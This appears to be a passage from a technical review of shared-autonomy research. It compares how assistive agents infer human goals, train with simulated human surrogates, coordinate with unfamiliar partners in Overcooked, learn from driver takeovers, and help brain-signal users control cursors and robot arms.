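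Alternatively, the agent can estimate the person's accuracy along with the goal. Suppose it starts by treating accuracies of 80 and 55 per cent as equally likely, then sees 11 presses of "left" and 9 of "right". Such a mixed record would be very unusual for someone who is 80 per cent accurate, so the agent gives the lower figure a probability of about 97 per cent. Its belief in the left cup is 0.61, close to the correct 0.60 and far from the 0.94 of the agent that always assumes 80 per cent accuracy. This works because neither candidate accuracy is below 50 per cent. The model still contains an assumption, but a weaker and more plausible one.

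Ascencio Trejo and colleagues enrich the human model differently, with their bank of five candidate human policies, each representing a different depth of reasoning about the robot. They assume the goal is known and fixed, so their robot estimates how the person reasons rather than what the person wants. This reverses goal inference, which assumes a planner and infers the reward, but both approaches sidestep Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by fixing either the planner or the reward.

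Each candidate starts with a probability of 0.2. After every short interval, the robot adds the gap between the measured movement and each candidate's prediction to a running total R_j, and sets

p_j ∝ e^(−βR_j)

With β = 1.2, a candidate is about 11 times as probable as another whose total error is 2 units larger. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all candidates, looking one interval ahead.

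In the first simulated task, this produced a total cost of 112, compared with 188 when the robot responded only to the most likely candidate and 155 when it averaged its stored responses. The robot's effort was 26, far less than the 182 and 122 under those alternatives, but the simulated human's effort was slightly higher, at 68 compared with 65 and 62. Whether this is better assistance depends on whose effort matters. A person recovering from a stroke might benefit from doing more of the work, but someone with little strength might not.

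The estimates were less accurate in the second task, which used a simulated arm with two joints. When the simulated human used the third candidate policy 83 per cent of the time, the robot ranked it first after a minute but gave it a probability of only 0.36.

These tests can't show what happens when a person doesn't fit the bank, because every simulated human drew its actions from the same five policies. A real operator could easily fall outside the bank by resting a hand on the controls or pursuing a goal the designer didn't consider. The experiments also set the forgetting factor to 1, so the robot never discounted old evidence, and they didn't test whether it can follow a person whose behavior changes.

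### Keeping the person's options open

An agent could also help without guessing the goal, by making sure the person can reach whatever it turns out to be. Empowerment measures this ability as the largest amount of information that the person's actions can carry about the resulting state. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in a given number of steps. If a wheelchair user can get to two rooms from the hallway, their empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent opens the doors to six more, it rises to 3 bits. The agent needs to know what the person's actions can do, but not which room the person wants or how reliably they steer.

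*AvE* (2020) adds human empowerment to an agent's ordinary reward. It compares this with goal inference and describes cases where empowerment helps but inference fails because the goal is ambiguous or missing from the agent's list of possible goals. Empowerment is slow to calculate in continuous systems, so the method uses a faster approximation for real-time control, which was tested with people in the lunar lander game. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduces a learned estimate of empowerment that works in larger problems, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

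An agent can maximise empowerment without inferring what the person wants, but it then gives an open broom cupboard as much weight as an open bathroom. Maximising empowerment can also discourage finishing a task. A lander on the ground can reach far fewer states than one in the air, so an agent that maximised only empowerment would tend to keep the craft flying. It needs another reward or the person's own inputs to bring the craft down.

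In the small grid worlds of *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), an agent that increases the empowerment of only one simulated person can substantially reduce another person's influence and reward, for instance when the two need the same space. Maximising everyone's empowerment together reduces this harm, but the person the agent was supposed to assist then earns less reward.

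## Can a simulated human stand in for a real one during training?

Learning by trial and error can take more practice than a person has time for, and some recent agents need far more than Schaff and Walter's did. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained each agent on 3 billion steps of a cooking game. That took about a day because their program simulates roughly 30,000 steps a second. A person making five moves a second would need 19 years. Researchers therefore often train the agent with a human surrogate, a program that imitates an operator, and test the result with real people.

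### Situations that the agent creates

Surrogates are hard to build because the agent's actions help determine which situations the surrogate must respond to. Suppose people lowering a peg by remote control always stay within two centimetres of the direct path. An untrained agent tries random corrections and may push the peg five centimetres to one side. No recording shows what a person would do there, but the surrogate still has to issue a command. If that command is unrealistic, the agent learns to assist behaviour that real people don't show.

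Even a small chance of leaving familiar situations adds up over many steps. If the pair has a 1 per cent chance of doing so at each step, it has an 87 per cent chance of doing so within 200 steps, which take about 13 seconds at 15 commands a second.

Sha and colleagues add a second requirement, that the surrogate be trainable on little data. A designer with enough recordings to imitate a skilled operator accurately could use them to train a robot to do the job alone.

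One way to simulate a human is to handicap a near-optimal policy, as Reddy and colleagues did with their laggy and noisy pilots. Such a pilot responds sensibly to most situations, but the designer needs a good policy to start from. Sha and colleagues trained an expert of this kind for comparison, using 2,000 successful runs that their finished assistant had produced, so they could only make it after solving the problem. The handicaps are also crude. A person who sees the workspace through one badly placed camera may misjudge depth in the same direction every time, which random noise doesn't reproduce.

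A cloned surrogate is a neural network trained to predict a person's action from the situation. Schaff and Walter trained an agent with clones for the lunar lander, and it worked well with real players. But the network has to extrapolate outside the recorded situations, where the data don't limit how wrong it can be.

Retrieval avoids extrapolation by storing the recordings and replaying the segment that best matches the current situation. The replayed actions are ones a person really took, though they might not take them in this situation.

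The surrogate can also learn from scratch alongside the agent, without recordings. It then practises in the situations the agent creates. But nothing keeps its behaviour close to that of people, and the two programs may develop habits that no person shares.

### Less than five minutes of recordings

Sha and colleagues chose retrieval for their robot arm. They recorded a person operating the arm for less than five minutes on each task, and they didn't have to remove failed attempts. The recordings also helped them match the simulator's friction and control settings to the real arm.

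To choose a command, the surrogate compares poses of the robot's hand. The mismatch between two of them is

d = α₁ × (distance) + α₂ × (angle between orientations) + α₃ × (difference in gripper opening)

with the weights α tuned on the recordings. The surrogate finds the few recorded commands with the smallest mismatch and picks one at random, favouring the closest. It then replays that command and the ones that followed it in the recording, between 5 and 15 in all, or up to a second of movement. Without this, it might switch at every step between a recording that approaches from the left and another that approaches from the right. Finally, the program adds bursts of smooth random error, so that the assistant also meets commands slightly different from the recorded ones.

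Each command is a target position for the hand, not a direction of movement, so a replayed command tends to pull the hand back when the assistant pushes it away from the recorded region. This may explain much of the method's stability, although Sha and colleagues attribute that stability more generally to staying within the recorded data.

They then trained a residual assistant with this surrogate in simulation and compared it with an assistant trained the same way with a clone. They built the clone from an equally short recording, which they expanded to 2,000 episodes by shifting and rotating whole movements. The table gives average progress over 1,000 simulated trials. For the peg, 1 means the hand reached the target pose and 0 means it ended at least 15 centimetres away. For the nut, 0 means at least 90 degrees of turning remained.

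| Simulated operator in the test | Peg, no assistant | Peg, assistant trained with clone | Peg, assistant trained with retrieval | Nut, no assistant | Nut, assistant trained with clone | Nut, assistant trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Laggy expert | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Noisy expert | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
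| Clone | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Retrieval | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

These scores are not success rates. A score of 0.93 on the peg could mean that every trial failed by ending a centimetre short, or that most trials succeeded and a few went badly wrong.

The assistant trained with the clone did badly even when paired with that same clone, which got further on the peg without it. So the assistant had never learned the task properly, and the change of partner wasn't the only problem. Sha and colleagues suggest that the pair rarely came near success while this assistant was exploring. It then settled into collecting the small rewards for things like keeping the hand upright. Their result is evidence against clones made from five minutes of data, but weaker evidence against clones in general, since Schaff and Walter's worked well in a simpler task.

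The assistant trained with retrieval helped most of the simulated operators, but its scores with the three experts are not independent evidence because those experts learned from the assistant's own successful runs.

### Novices, experienced operators and three assembly tasks

Sixteen people then operated the real arm, with no further training of the assistant. Everyone had five minutes to warm up and then alternated between direct and assisted control. Twelve were novices, who had recorded fewer than 20 movements with such a system. They either fitted a gear onto its shaft between other gears, making 10 attempts with each type of control, or inserted a peg, making 8 attempts with each. Four experienced operators, each with at least 50 earlier recordings, threaded a nut onto a bolt, making 5 attempts with each type of control. Dropping the part or pressing too hard counted as failure.

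Success rates were higher with the assistant on all three tasks, and completion times generally fell. The largest improvement Sha and colleagues report, based on 20 attempts per method, is up to 30 per cent in nut threading, where unassisted operators often lost the alignment or turned the nut too little. In the peg task, the assistant steadied the hand above the peg but let the person decide when to grasp. Participants also reported a lower workload and more satisfaction.

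On the gear task, novices also tried the assistant trained with the clone. They succeeded more often and finished faster with the assistant trained with retrieval, and felt that it followed their intentions better. The test was fairly favorable to the clone, because the gear was its assistant's best task in simulation, with scores between 0.70 and 0.98.

Sha and colleagues conclude that the assistant makes novices more successful and experienced operators more efficient. But the two groups did different tasks, which may explain the difference. All 16 participants were male students aged 20 to 30, and they knew which method they were using. They were also told to concentrate on coarse movements and let the assistant correct the details, whereas the surrogate replayed the behaviour of people working alone. The assistant therefore coped with some change in behaviour, but the participants had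 been instructed to change in a way that suited it.

The assisted attempts were also useful as training data. Sha and colleagues trained robots to insert the gear without a person, using equal numbers of successful demonstrations from each method. The robot trained on assisted demonstrations inserted the gear in 9 of 20 trials, while the one trained on unassisted demonstrations never did.

### A partner that learns alongside the robot

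Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, tested a surrogate that learns together with the robot. In their simulated task, a person and a robot both apply force to one surgical instrument, which moves according to the sum of the two forces. They have to guide it along a straight path, around a ball in the way, and to within a centimetre of a goal in 20 seconds.

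The robot trained with one of two partners. The first follows a fixed rule that works like a spring and a damper:

force = 0.6 × (position error) + 0.075 × (velocity error)

The errors are measured from a point that moves along the path about four centimetres ahead of the instrument, so the spring normally pulls forward with 0.024 newtons. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga tuned this rule to the task rather than fitting it to people. The second partner is a neural network that started with no knowledge of the task and learned at the same time as the robot. They describe the network as a computational training partner, not a validated model of how human nerves and muscles work.

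Robots trained with each partner using three learning methods. MADDPG and rMAPPO, two established methods for training several agents together, penalize going near the obstacle. The third, an "epigraph" method, treats staying clear of it as a constraint. Two people then used a hand-held device to operate the simulated instrument, and each made five attempts with every robot.

| Learning method | Training partner | Successes with people | Average time | Share of time the two forces opposed each other |
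|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Fixed rule | 10 of 10 | 9.2 s | 59% |
| MADDPG | Learned | 9 of 10 | 13.1 s | 90% |
| rMAPPO | Fixed rule | 10 of 10 | 10.4 s | 69% |
| rMAPPO | Learned | 7 of 10 | 15.0 s | 99.7% |
| Epigraph | Fixed rule | 10 of 10 | 9.1 s | 26% |
| Epigraph | Learned | 10 of 10 | 11.1 s | 94% |

Under all three methods, people finished faster and fought the robot less when the robot had trained with the simple rule. One plausible reason is that two programs learning together can settle on any pair of forces with the right sum. Suppose the instrument needs a push of 0.01 newtons to the right. The robot might learn to push right with 0.03 newtons while its partner pushes left with 0.02. A person who pushes gently to the right then gets far too much movement and has to learn to push against the robot. In simulation, the MADDPG and rMAPPO robots and their learned partners did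 often push in opposite directions.

The scores in simulation did not predict which robot would work best with people. Among the three robots with a learned partner, rMAPPO had the highest overall score with that partner, at 353, followed by MADDPG at 266 and the epigraph method at 120. With people, the order was reversed for both successes and time. None of the three reached the goal before time ran out in simulation, but most attempts with people succeeded. The operators evidently made up for some of the robots' shortcomings.

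Two people and ten attempts per robot are too few for a firm conclusion, and the difference between 7 and 10 successes could be luck. The comparison may also favour the fixed rule. The hand-held device does not measure force, so a program computes the operator's push from the gap between the device and the instrument, using another spring-and-damper formula. A robot trained with a spring had therefore already trained with similar forces. The program's settings also came from earlier movements by the same two people.

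### Working with a stranger

An agent that trains with a single partner learns that partner's habits, so researchers who want it to work with new people usually train it with many partners. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a plan first, and it may practise with a pool of existing teammates. In zero-shot coordination, the training process must generate the practice partners itself, and the agent's score depends on how well it works with a new partner from the start.

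Most of this research uses games in which each player controls a separate character. Schaff and Walter would call this teaming rather than shared control, but the training problem is the same.

The simplest source of partners is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents trained this way can coordinate badly with partners they didn't train with. In one of the paper's games, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals. There are 24 equally good ways to divide the goals, and each round of training settles on one. Agents that trained together scored 990 points, but agents mixed from separate rounds scored only 77.

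The standard test is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen to make and deliver soup. Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted it for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They found that agents did much better when paired with each other than with a person. They also recorded people playing, and researchers still use these recordings to build human proxies, which are agents that imitate the recorded players.

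McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, ran a similar comparison online. Their self-play agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per game when paired with a copy of itself and substantially fewer when paired with people. The 23 people who played with the agent showed no significant improvement over 20 games, while 18 pairs of people improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, and that this hid whatever the people were learning. The study mainly demonstrated their software.

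*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, a training method that needs no human recordings. It first trains several agents separately by self-play and saves copies from different stages of training. The final agent then practises with all of these copies. The separately trained agents have different habits, and the early copies stand in for clumsy or inexperienced people.

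### Forty people, then seventy-three

Kang and colleagues get more varied partners by making parts of the game unattractive. While a practice partner is learning, it loses points for being near a chosen situation s̃, such as standing in a certain corridor:

modified reward = reward − α / (distance from s̃ + ε)

Here α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner has to find another way to do the job, perhaps by walking round the kitchen in the opposite direction. Blocking the wrong situation makes a partner useless, since a cook who can't go near the plates can't serve anything. The program therefore estimates how much each block would hurt the partner's performance and gradually comes to avoid the most damaging ones. The final agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself.

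The table shows scores in two kitchens, where each soup is worth 20 points. "Strangers" are agents trained separately by the same method.

| Training method | Counter Circuit, with copies | Counter Circuit, with strangers | Coordination Ring, with copies | Coordination Ring, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

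Removing either kind of practice partner lowered the score with strangers in Counter Circuit. It fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies.

Forty people then played one-minute games with agents from seven methods in five kitchens, without knowing which method each agent came from. State blocking had the highest score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery, and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking's main settings separately for each kitchen, which may have given it some advantage.

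Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a group of agents by self-play in thousands of randomly generated layouts, saved copies from early, middle and late in training, and then trained the final agent with all of these copies as partners. The final agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next step, which it couldn't do well without anticipating its partner's move.

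Seventy-three people recruited online played in two kitchens with agents from six methods. The new agent scored significantly higher than the others, and participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never trained in these two kitchens, while four of the other five agents had trained specifically for them.

The agent's internal activity also contained information about its partner's skill. A simple classifier trained on that activity could tell early copies from late ones better than chance. Its estimates for human partners loosely matched the experience they reported. With a weak simulated partner, the agent was more likely to put its last onion in the pot that would complete a soup. With a strong one, it more often used the nearest pot and relied on the partner to finish the other.

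More variety among practice partners does not always produce a better agent. Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each of four groups differed in their choices. Their own group had the lowest average difference, at 0.30, and a rival method called CoMeDi had the highest, at 0.43, but people scored lower with CoMeDi. The methods also differ in other ways, so the measure might still be useful when everything else is equal.

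### Do scores with surrogates predict scores with people?

Whether a simulated human can stand in for a real one depends on which simulation is used to score the agent. An agent's score with a copy of itself is a poor guide to how well it will work with others. In Counter Circuit, self-play scored 158 and fictitious co-play 103 when each agent was paired with its own copy, but with unfamiliar partners self-play scored 32 and fictitious co-play 107. McDonald and Gonzalez's agent also did much better with its copy than with people.

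Separately trained agents and proxies cloned from human play are better stand-ins. In both of the 2026 Overcooked studies, the method that ranked first with these surrogates also ranked first with people. This is encouraging, but almost any sensible test will rank a method first when it is well ahead. Designers usually need to choose between close competitors. To show whether surrogates can help with that choice, a study would have to score many agents with both surrogates and people, then check how closely the two rankings agree. The Overcooked studies each compared six or seven methods to find the best one. Scores are also less reliable than rankings, since Kang and colleagues generally saw lower scores with people than between agents.

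The robot results are more mixed. Retrieval beat cloning both in simulation and with novices, but in the surgical task the ranking in simulation was reversed. The choice of simulated operator can also greatly change how well an assistant appears to work. On the nut task, Sha and colleagues' assistant scored 0.81 with the retrieval surrogate and 0.21 with the clone, although both surrogates were built from a few minutes of human recordings.

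A surrogate can still be useful for training even if it predicts human behaviour poorly. The spring and the half-trained cook were unrealistic models of people, but practising with them produced agents that real people could work with. A training partner needs to expose the agent to enough of the situations that people will create. A surrogate used for testing has to make the same mistakes as people, about as often, and change its behaviour when they would.

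Most surrogates fail on the last point because they stay the same throughout the test. The pairs of people in McDonald and Gonzalez's study improved over 20 games, which a cloned player with a fixed policy can't do. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate assumes people act the same way with the assistant as without it, and they suggest updating the surrogate while people use the system. With retrieval, a few more minutes of recordings made with the assistant switched on could be enough to build a new surrogate.

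## Through which channels can the human and the agent inform each other?

A person who is present can give the agent information that no surrogate has, such as today's goal or a warning that the agent is about to hit something. A channel is any way for the person and the agent to pass information to each other. Channels differ in who starts the exchange, what it reveals and how much work it requires from the person.

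| Channel | Who starts it | What it reveals | Cost to the person | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control inputs | Operator, all the time | Actions, and through them the goal | None beyond operating the system | Tremor, delay, reactions to the agent's own behaviour |
| Outcomes of joint actions | Neither; each step produces one | Errors, and sometimes the operator's action | None extra, but failures may be expensive | Unclear whose action caused the result |
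| Takeovers and corrections | Operator, or the agent by request | An error, and often a better action | Constant watching, quick reactions | Late, missed, overcautious or clumsy takeovers |
| Physical force | Operator, by pushing on the wheel or arm | The wanted change of movement, and how strongly | Muscular effort | Reflexes, the weight of a resting hand |
| Ratings | Usually the agent | Errors, or which of two attempts was better | A short interruption | Shifting standards, doubt about what the rating covers |
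| Language | Either | Goals, reasons, facts about the world | Time to speak or type | Ambiguity, recognition mistakes |
| Gaze | Operator, mostly without meaning to | Attention, and often the next goal | Little, apart from a camera | People look at things they don't want |
| Neural signals | Operator | Intended movements | A cap or surgery, calibration, concentration | Very weak signals that drift from day to day |
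| Answers to queries | Agent | Whatever the agent asked, often an action | An interruption | Wrong or late answers |

The channels overlap. For example, a driver who wrenches the wheel away from the agent sends it a control input, a force and a correction at the same time.

### What a takeover implies, and what its absence implies

A person can watch an agent drive and take the wheel when something looks wrong. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) describes several methods that learn from these takeovers. One of them, RLIF, gives the agent a reward of −1 for the action just before the takeover, which implies that every action that doesn't lead to a takeover was acceptable.

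That implication depends on the person paying attention. Suppose 10 per cent of moments are dangerous, and an attentive person takes over in 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and, out of caution, in 5 per cent of the safe ones. A second person behaves the same way when watching but looks away half the time.

| | Chance of danger after a takeover | Chance of danger without a takeover |
|---|---|---|
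| Always attentive | 67% | 1.2% |
| Attentive half the time | 67% | 5.9% |

A takeover is equally good evidence whether or not the person is often distracted, because someone who isn't looking doesn't take over. But the absence of a takeover is much less reassuring when the person is often distracted, and an agent that can't see where the person is looking can't tell which case applies.

The person's reaction time can also make RLIF penalise the wrong action. If the person needs half a second to react and the agent acts ten times a second, the mistake happened about five actions before the takeover. Reinforcement learning partly corrects this by passing the penalty back to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, an action five steps earlier still receives about 95 per cent of the penalty, but so do any harmless actions in between.

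If a program decides when the human should take over, the human does not have to watch constantly, but the program needs a good rule. Xue and colleagues show two rules failing on the same simulated drive. The first program requested help when the agent was uncertain, and it missed a moment when the car was pointing the wrong way. Uncertainty falls once the agent has visited a place a few times, whether or not the place is safe. The second program imitated people's past takeovers and requested help at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

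### Learning from ratings instead of demonstrations

Xue and colleagues' own system, agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA), assumes that people judge better than they drive. It has a learning agent, which drives, and a gating agent, which decides when to hand over. The gating agent estimates the long-term value Q of both options and calls on the human when

Q(s, human) > Q(s, agent)

The human then drives for four steps and reports whether the moment was worth an intervention and whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one, worse or about the same.

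The comparisons train a reward model. If the model's rewards for one stretch total 1 more than its rewards for another, it predicts a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent, that the person will prefer the first. The gating agent's reward is the answer to the first question plus 0.03 times the reward model's total for the stretch. So if a request was justified but the person then drove badly, the gating agent is rewarded for the request but also learns that handing over to this person in that situation doesn't help much.

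The learning agent gets a reward of −1 for the action before each handover and 0 for its other actions. It never copies the human's driving, so it doesn't learn a clumsy human's habits. The human contributes to its training mainly by getting the car out of trouble so that practice can continue.

A weakness of this design is that people rate only the requests that the gating agent makes. If it makes no request in a dangerous moment, nobody reports the omission. In such cases the gating agent has to rely on the reward model, which was trained on human driving and, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge, generalises poorly to the learning agent's behaviour.

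They also prove that the combined driver does at least as well as the better of the human and the learning agent, minus 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the reward model's largest error. At γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 20,000ε. If the true reward is between 0 and 1 per step, the total can't exceed 100, so the guarantee is uninformative unless the reward model is accurate to within 0.005 everywhere.

The experiments used three simulated walking tasks, in which neural networks of different skill levels took the human's place. The scores below are averages over those levels, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

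| Version | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF, for comparison | 92 | 83 | 16 |
| AGSA | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| AGSA without comparisons of stretches | 72 | 36 | 83 |
| AGSA without ratings of requests | 82 | 100 | 85 |
| AGSA with 10 human steps per handover instead of 4 | 31 | 64 | 80 |

Both kinds of rating helped, but the comparisons helped more than the request ratings. However, the program generated the comparisons from the task's true reward and the request ratings from an expert's value estimates. These tests therefore show how well AGSA can work when its judges are nearly perfect, and that assumption about the judges is the one that most needs testing.

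Students then trained agents in a driving simulator they hardly knew, with random delays and speed changes added to make the students drive worse. Each method in the next table had 20,000 steps of driving. Afterwards the agents drove alone on new roads.

| Method | Who decides on takeovers | Steps that needed the human | Safety violations in training | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | Human | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |
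| RLIF | Human | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| Uncertainty rule | Program | 17,300 | 55 | 0% |
| Imitated takeovers | Program | 9,400 | 66 | 0% |
| AGSA | Program | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |

AGSA did best on all three measures, although its agent still failed on 60 per cent of the new drives. The agent also had more safety violations per test drive than RLIF's (5.8 compared with 3.9), perhaps because it drove further. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

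On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the concentration they needed at 1.6 with AGSA and 4.7 with RLIF, and their anxiety at 2.0 and 4.3 respectively. With AGSA, they still had to be available for about 40 per cent of the steps. In Abbink and colleagues' terms, AGSA trades control instead of sharing it, and the person is no longer involved once training ends.

### What the operator was about to do

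Removing the person after training is a mistake if the person can see something the agent can't. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) make this argument in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* with a simulated physician who decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. Both the physician and the agent know the patient's corticosteroid level, but only the physician knows the patient's mood and whether the patient is poor. These two facts affect how well the drug works.

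The physician in this example picks the worse option every time. One can use Zhang and Bareinboim's probabilities to calculate how often the patient is healthy under different rules.

| Corticosteroid level | Drug or no drug, ignoring the physician | Physician's choice | Opposite of the physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% either way | 25% | 85% |
| High | 45% either way | 15% | 75% |

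An agent that ignores the physician sees no immediate difference between giving the drug and withholding it, because the benefits and harms cancel out across patients it can't tell apart. But the physician's choice depends on the hidden facts, so once the agent hears what the physician intends to do, it knows that the other option is better for this patient and chooses it.

In simulation, an agent that learned in this way kept patients healthy at about 79 per cent of visits, compared with 19 per cent for the physician alone, 49 per cent for random treatment and 50 per cent for an agent that ignored the physician. More data can't close the gap between the two agents, since in one experiment the agent that ignored the physician already had a perfect model of how the drug affects patients with each corticosteroid level.

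Zhang and Bareinboim prove that knowing the operator's intended action never makes the best possible policy worse, because the agent can always ignore it. They also prove that it adds nothing if the operator's choice depends only on things the agent also sees. So the value of this channel depends on what the operator knows, and only indirectly on how well the operator decides.

The agent has to learn the effect of each action for each of the operator's intentions, which takes more data than ignoring the operator. Records of the operator working alone can provide some of this data. In a medical example, the agent had 5,000 records of a physician working alone. The intended and actual treatments were the same in these records, so the agent could learn from them what happens when it follows the physician's advice. It then converged after 2 rounds of training instead of 25, but it still had to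 find out for itself what happens when it overrules the physician.

The example makes two simplifying assumptions. First, it redraws the patient's mood and wealth independently at every visit, so the agent can treat the physician's latest intention as part of the state. In practice, poverty persists, so past intentions would also be informative and the agent would face a POMDP. Second, the physician never reacts to being overruled. A physician who noticed that the agent always did the opposite might start naming the treatment they didn't want, and the agent's rule would then select the wrong treatment.

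Many shared-control systems already let the agent observe the human's attempted actions. In the lunar lander, the agent sees the pilot's key press before it fires the engines. A lane-change guard could record the attempts it blocks if it has a sensor on the steering wheel.

### Brain signals with a copilot

Someone who can't move a joystick may still be able to intend a movement. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through a cap, without surgery, but the signals are weak and noisy. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined these signals with an agent that had information about the possible goals. The participants were three people without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down.

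The man tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still. A neural network and an adaptive filter turned these four states into left, right, up and down movements of a cursor. Eye movements also show up in EEG, so the researchers had to make sure that the network wasn't relying on them. They trained it on a task in which the words "left leg" could appear anywhere on the screen, so that looking at the words gave no clue to the intended movement.

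In the main test, participants moved the cursor to one of eight targets, each 2.3 centimetres wide, and held it there for half a second. The copilot used the decoded movement to estimate the probability of each target and pulled the cursor towards the likely ones. It had learned to do this with simulated brain signals.

With the copilot, the three unimpaired participants hit 2.3 times as many targets per minute, and the paralysed man 4.3 times as many. For the version published in 2025, Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* gives his improvement as almost four times. The copilot mainly helped to keep the cursor on the target, cutting the median time between the first touch and success from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. It did not significantly change how soon the cursor first touched the target. Choosing one of eight targets takes only three bits of information,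 which a noisy channel can deliver in a few seconds. The copilot could itself supply the steady stream of small corrections needed to hold the cursor still.

Participants also used a robot arm to move a chosen block to a chosen cross on a table. A camera found the blocks and crosses, and the copilot grasped or released a block whenever the hand came within 2.5 centimetres of a suitable spot. Without the copilot, participants had to hover over the spot. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) gives the number of successful attempts:

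| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired, H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer task with four blocks, the paralysed man put 93 per cent of the blocks in the right place and typically needed about six and a half minutes. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he couldn't do the task without the copilot. The supplement lists unassisted attempts only for the one-block task, but he failed that task 32 times, so he is very unlikely to have managed four blocks in a row.

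These results come from people whose signals the system could read. Two other people with paraplegia tried it for a day, but the researchers couldn't decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. The researchers also excluded from the results a day when the paralysed participant had strong phantom pain and the decoder didn't work. The copilot can make up for imprecise signals, but it needs some signal. Its advantage also disappears in tasks without a short list of goals, such as drawing.

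Other bodily signals can be faster than EEG. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, seven able-bodied men used a motorised arm support to drink from a cup. The person started each stage, such as reaching or grasping, and the machine carried it out. Participants had successfully started 75 per cent of the stages within 1.9 seconds using eye movements, compared with 4.1 seconds using EEG. But people who can't control their eyes can't use this method, and an agent that reads eye movements as commands has to ignore ordinary glances.

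### Joysticks that change meaning, and corrections in words

A narrow channel can carry more information if the meaning of its signals changes during the task. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020), a person uses a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint robot arm while eating. At first, pushing the stick left or right selects a piece of food. As the robot becomes more confident about which piece the person wants, the same push starts to turn the fork so that the person can cut or scoop.

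A learned function translates the joystick input z into a movement of the arm:

a_h = φ(z, s, b)

Here s is the arm's position and b is the robot's belief about the goal. The robot then blends a_h with its own movement towards the likely goals. The danger is that the person can't see b. If the robot is confident about the wrong piece of tofu, a push meant to reject that piece may only tilt the fork. Jeon and colleagues therefore train the function with a reward for keeping inputs available that move the arm towards each of the other goals.

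A single spoken correction could show the agent which goal the human has. In the earlier example with two cups, each correct key press multiplies the odds by 4. If a speech recogniser gets "the left one" right 95 per cent of the time, hearing it multiplies the odds by 19, slightly more than two key presses do. Words can also express things that no joystick movement can, such as "that cup is hot". But a sentence takes a second or more to say, and an arm that receives 15 commands a second carries out at least 15 in that time. It may also be unclear whether "left" means the speaker's left or the robot's.

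*No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) combines both channels. A person steers a robot arm with a simple controller whose effect depends on an instruction in ordinary language. When the person adds a correction such as "to the right" during the movement, the robot changes what the controller does, and the person keeps steering. In a user study with a real arm, people completed more of the tasks this way than with a robot that carried out one instruction on its own, or with shared control that took only one instruction at the start. They also preferred it. The study shows that correcting the robot midway is useful, but not that words are the best way to do so, because neither alternative offered another means of correction, such as a button for switching between goals.

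### Making the agent's policy less hidden

The agent's policy is also hidden from the human, and a person who misreads the agent gives it misleading inputs. Xue and colleagues' gating agent already informs the human through its requests. A request means "take over now", and the absence of one suggests that nobody needs to watch. This let participants relax, but if the agent misses a danger, the human may miss it too.

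Haptic guidance, such as a motor that pushes on the steering wheel, lets the driver feel which way the agent is steering in time to resist. But the push also moves the driver's hands, so the agent has to measure the driver's force separately, or it will mistake its own steering for the driver's.

Displays, such as the highlighted target in Farhadi and colleagues' cursor system, avoid this problem. But a display takes the person's eyes off the task, which matters more in a car than on a screen the person is already watching.

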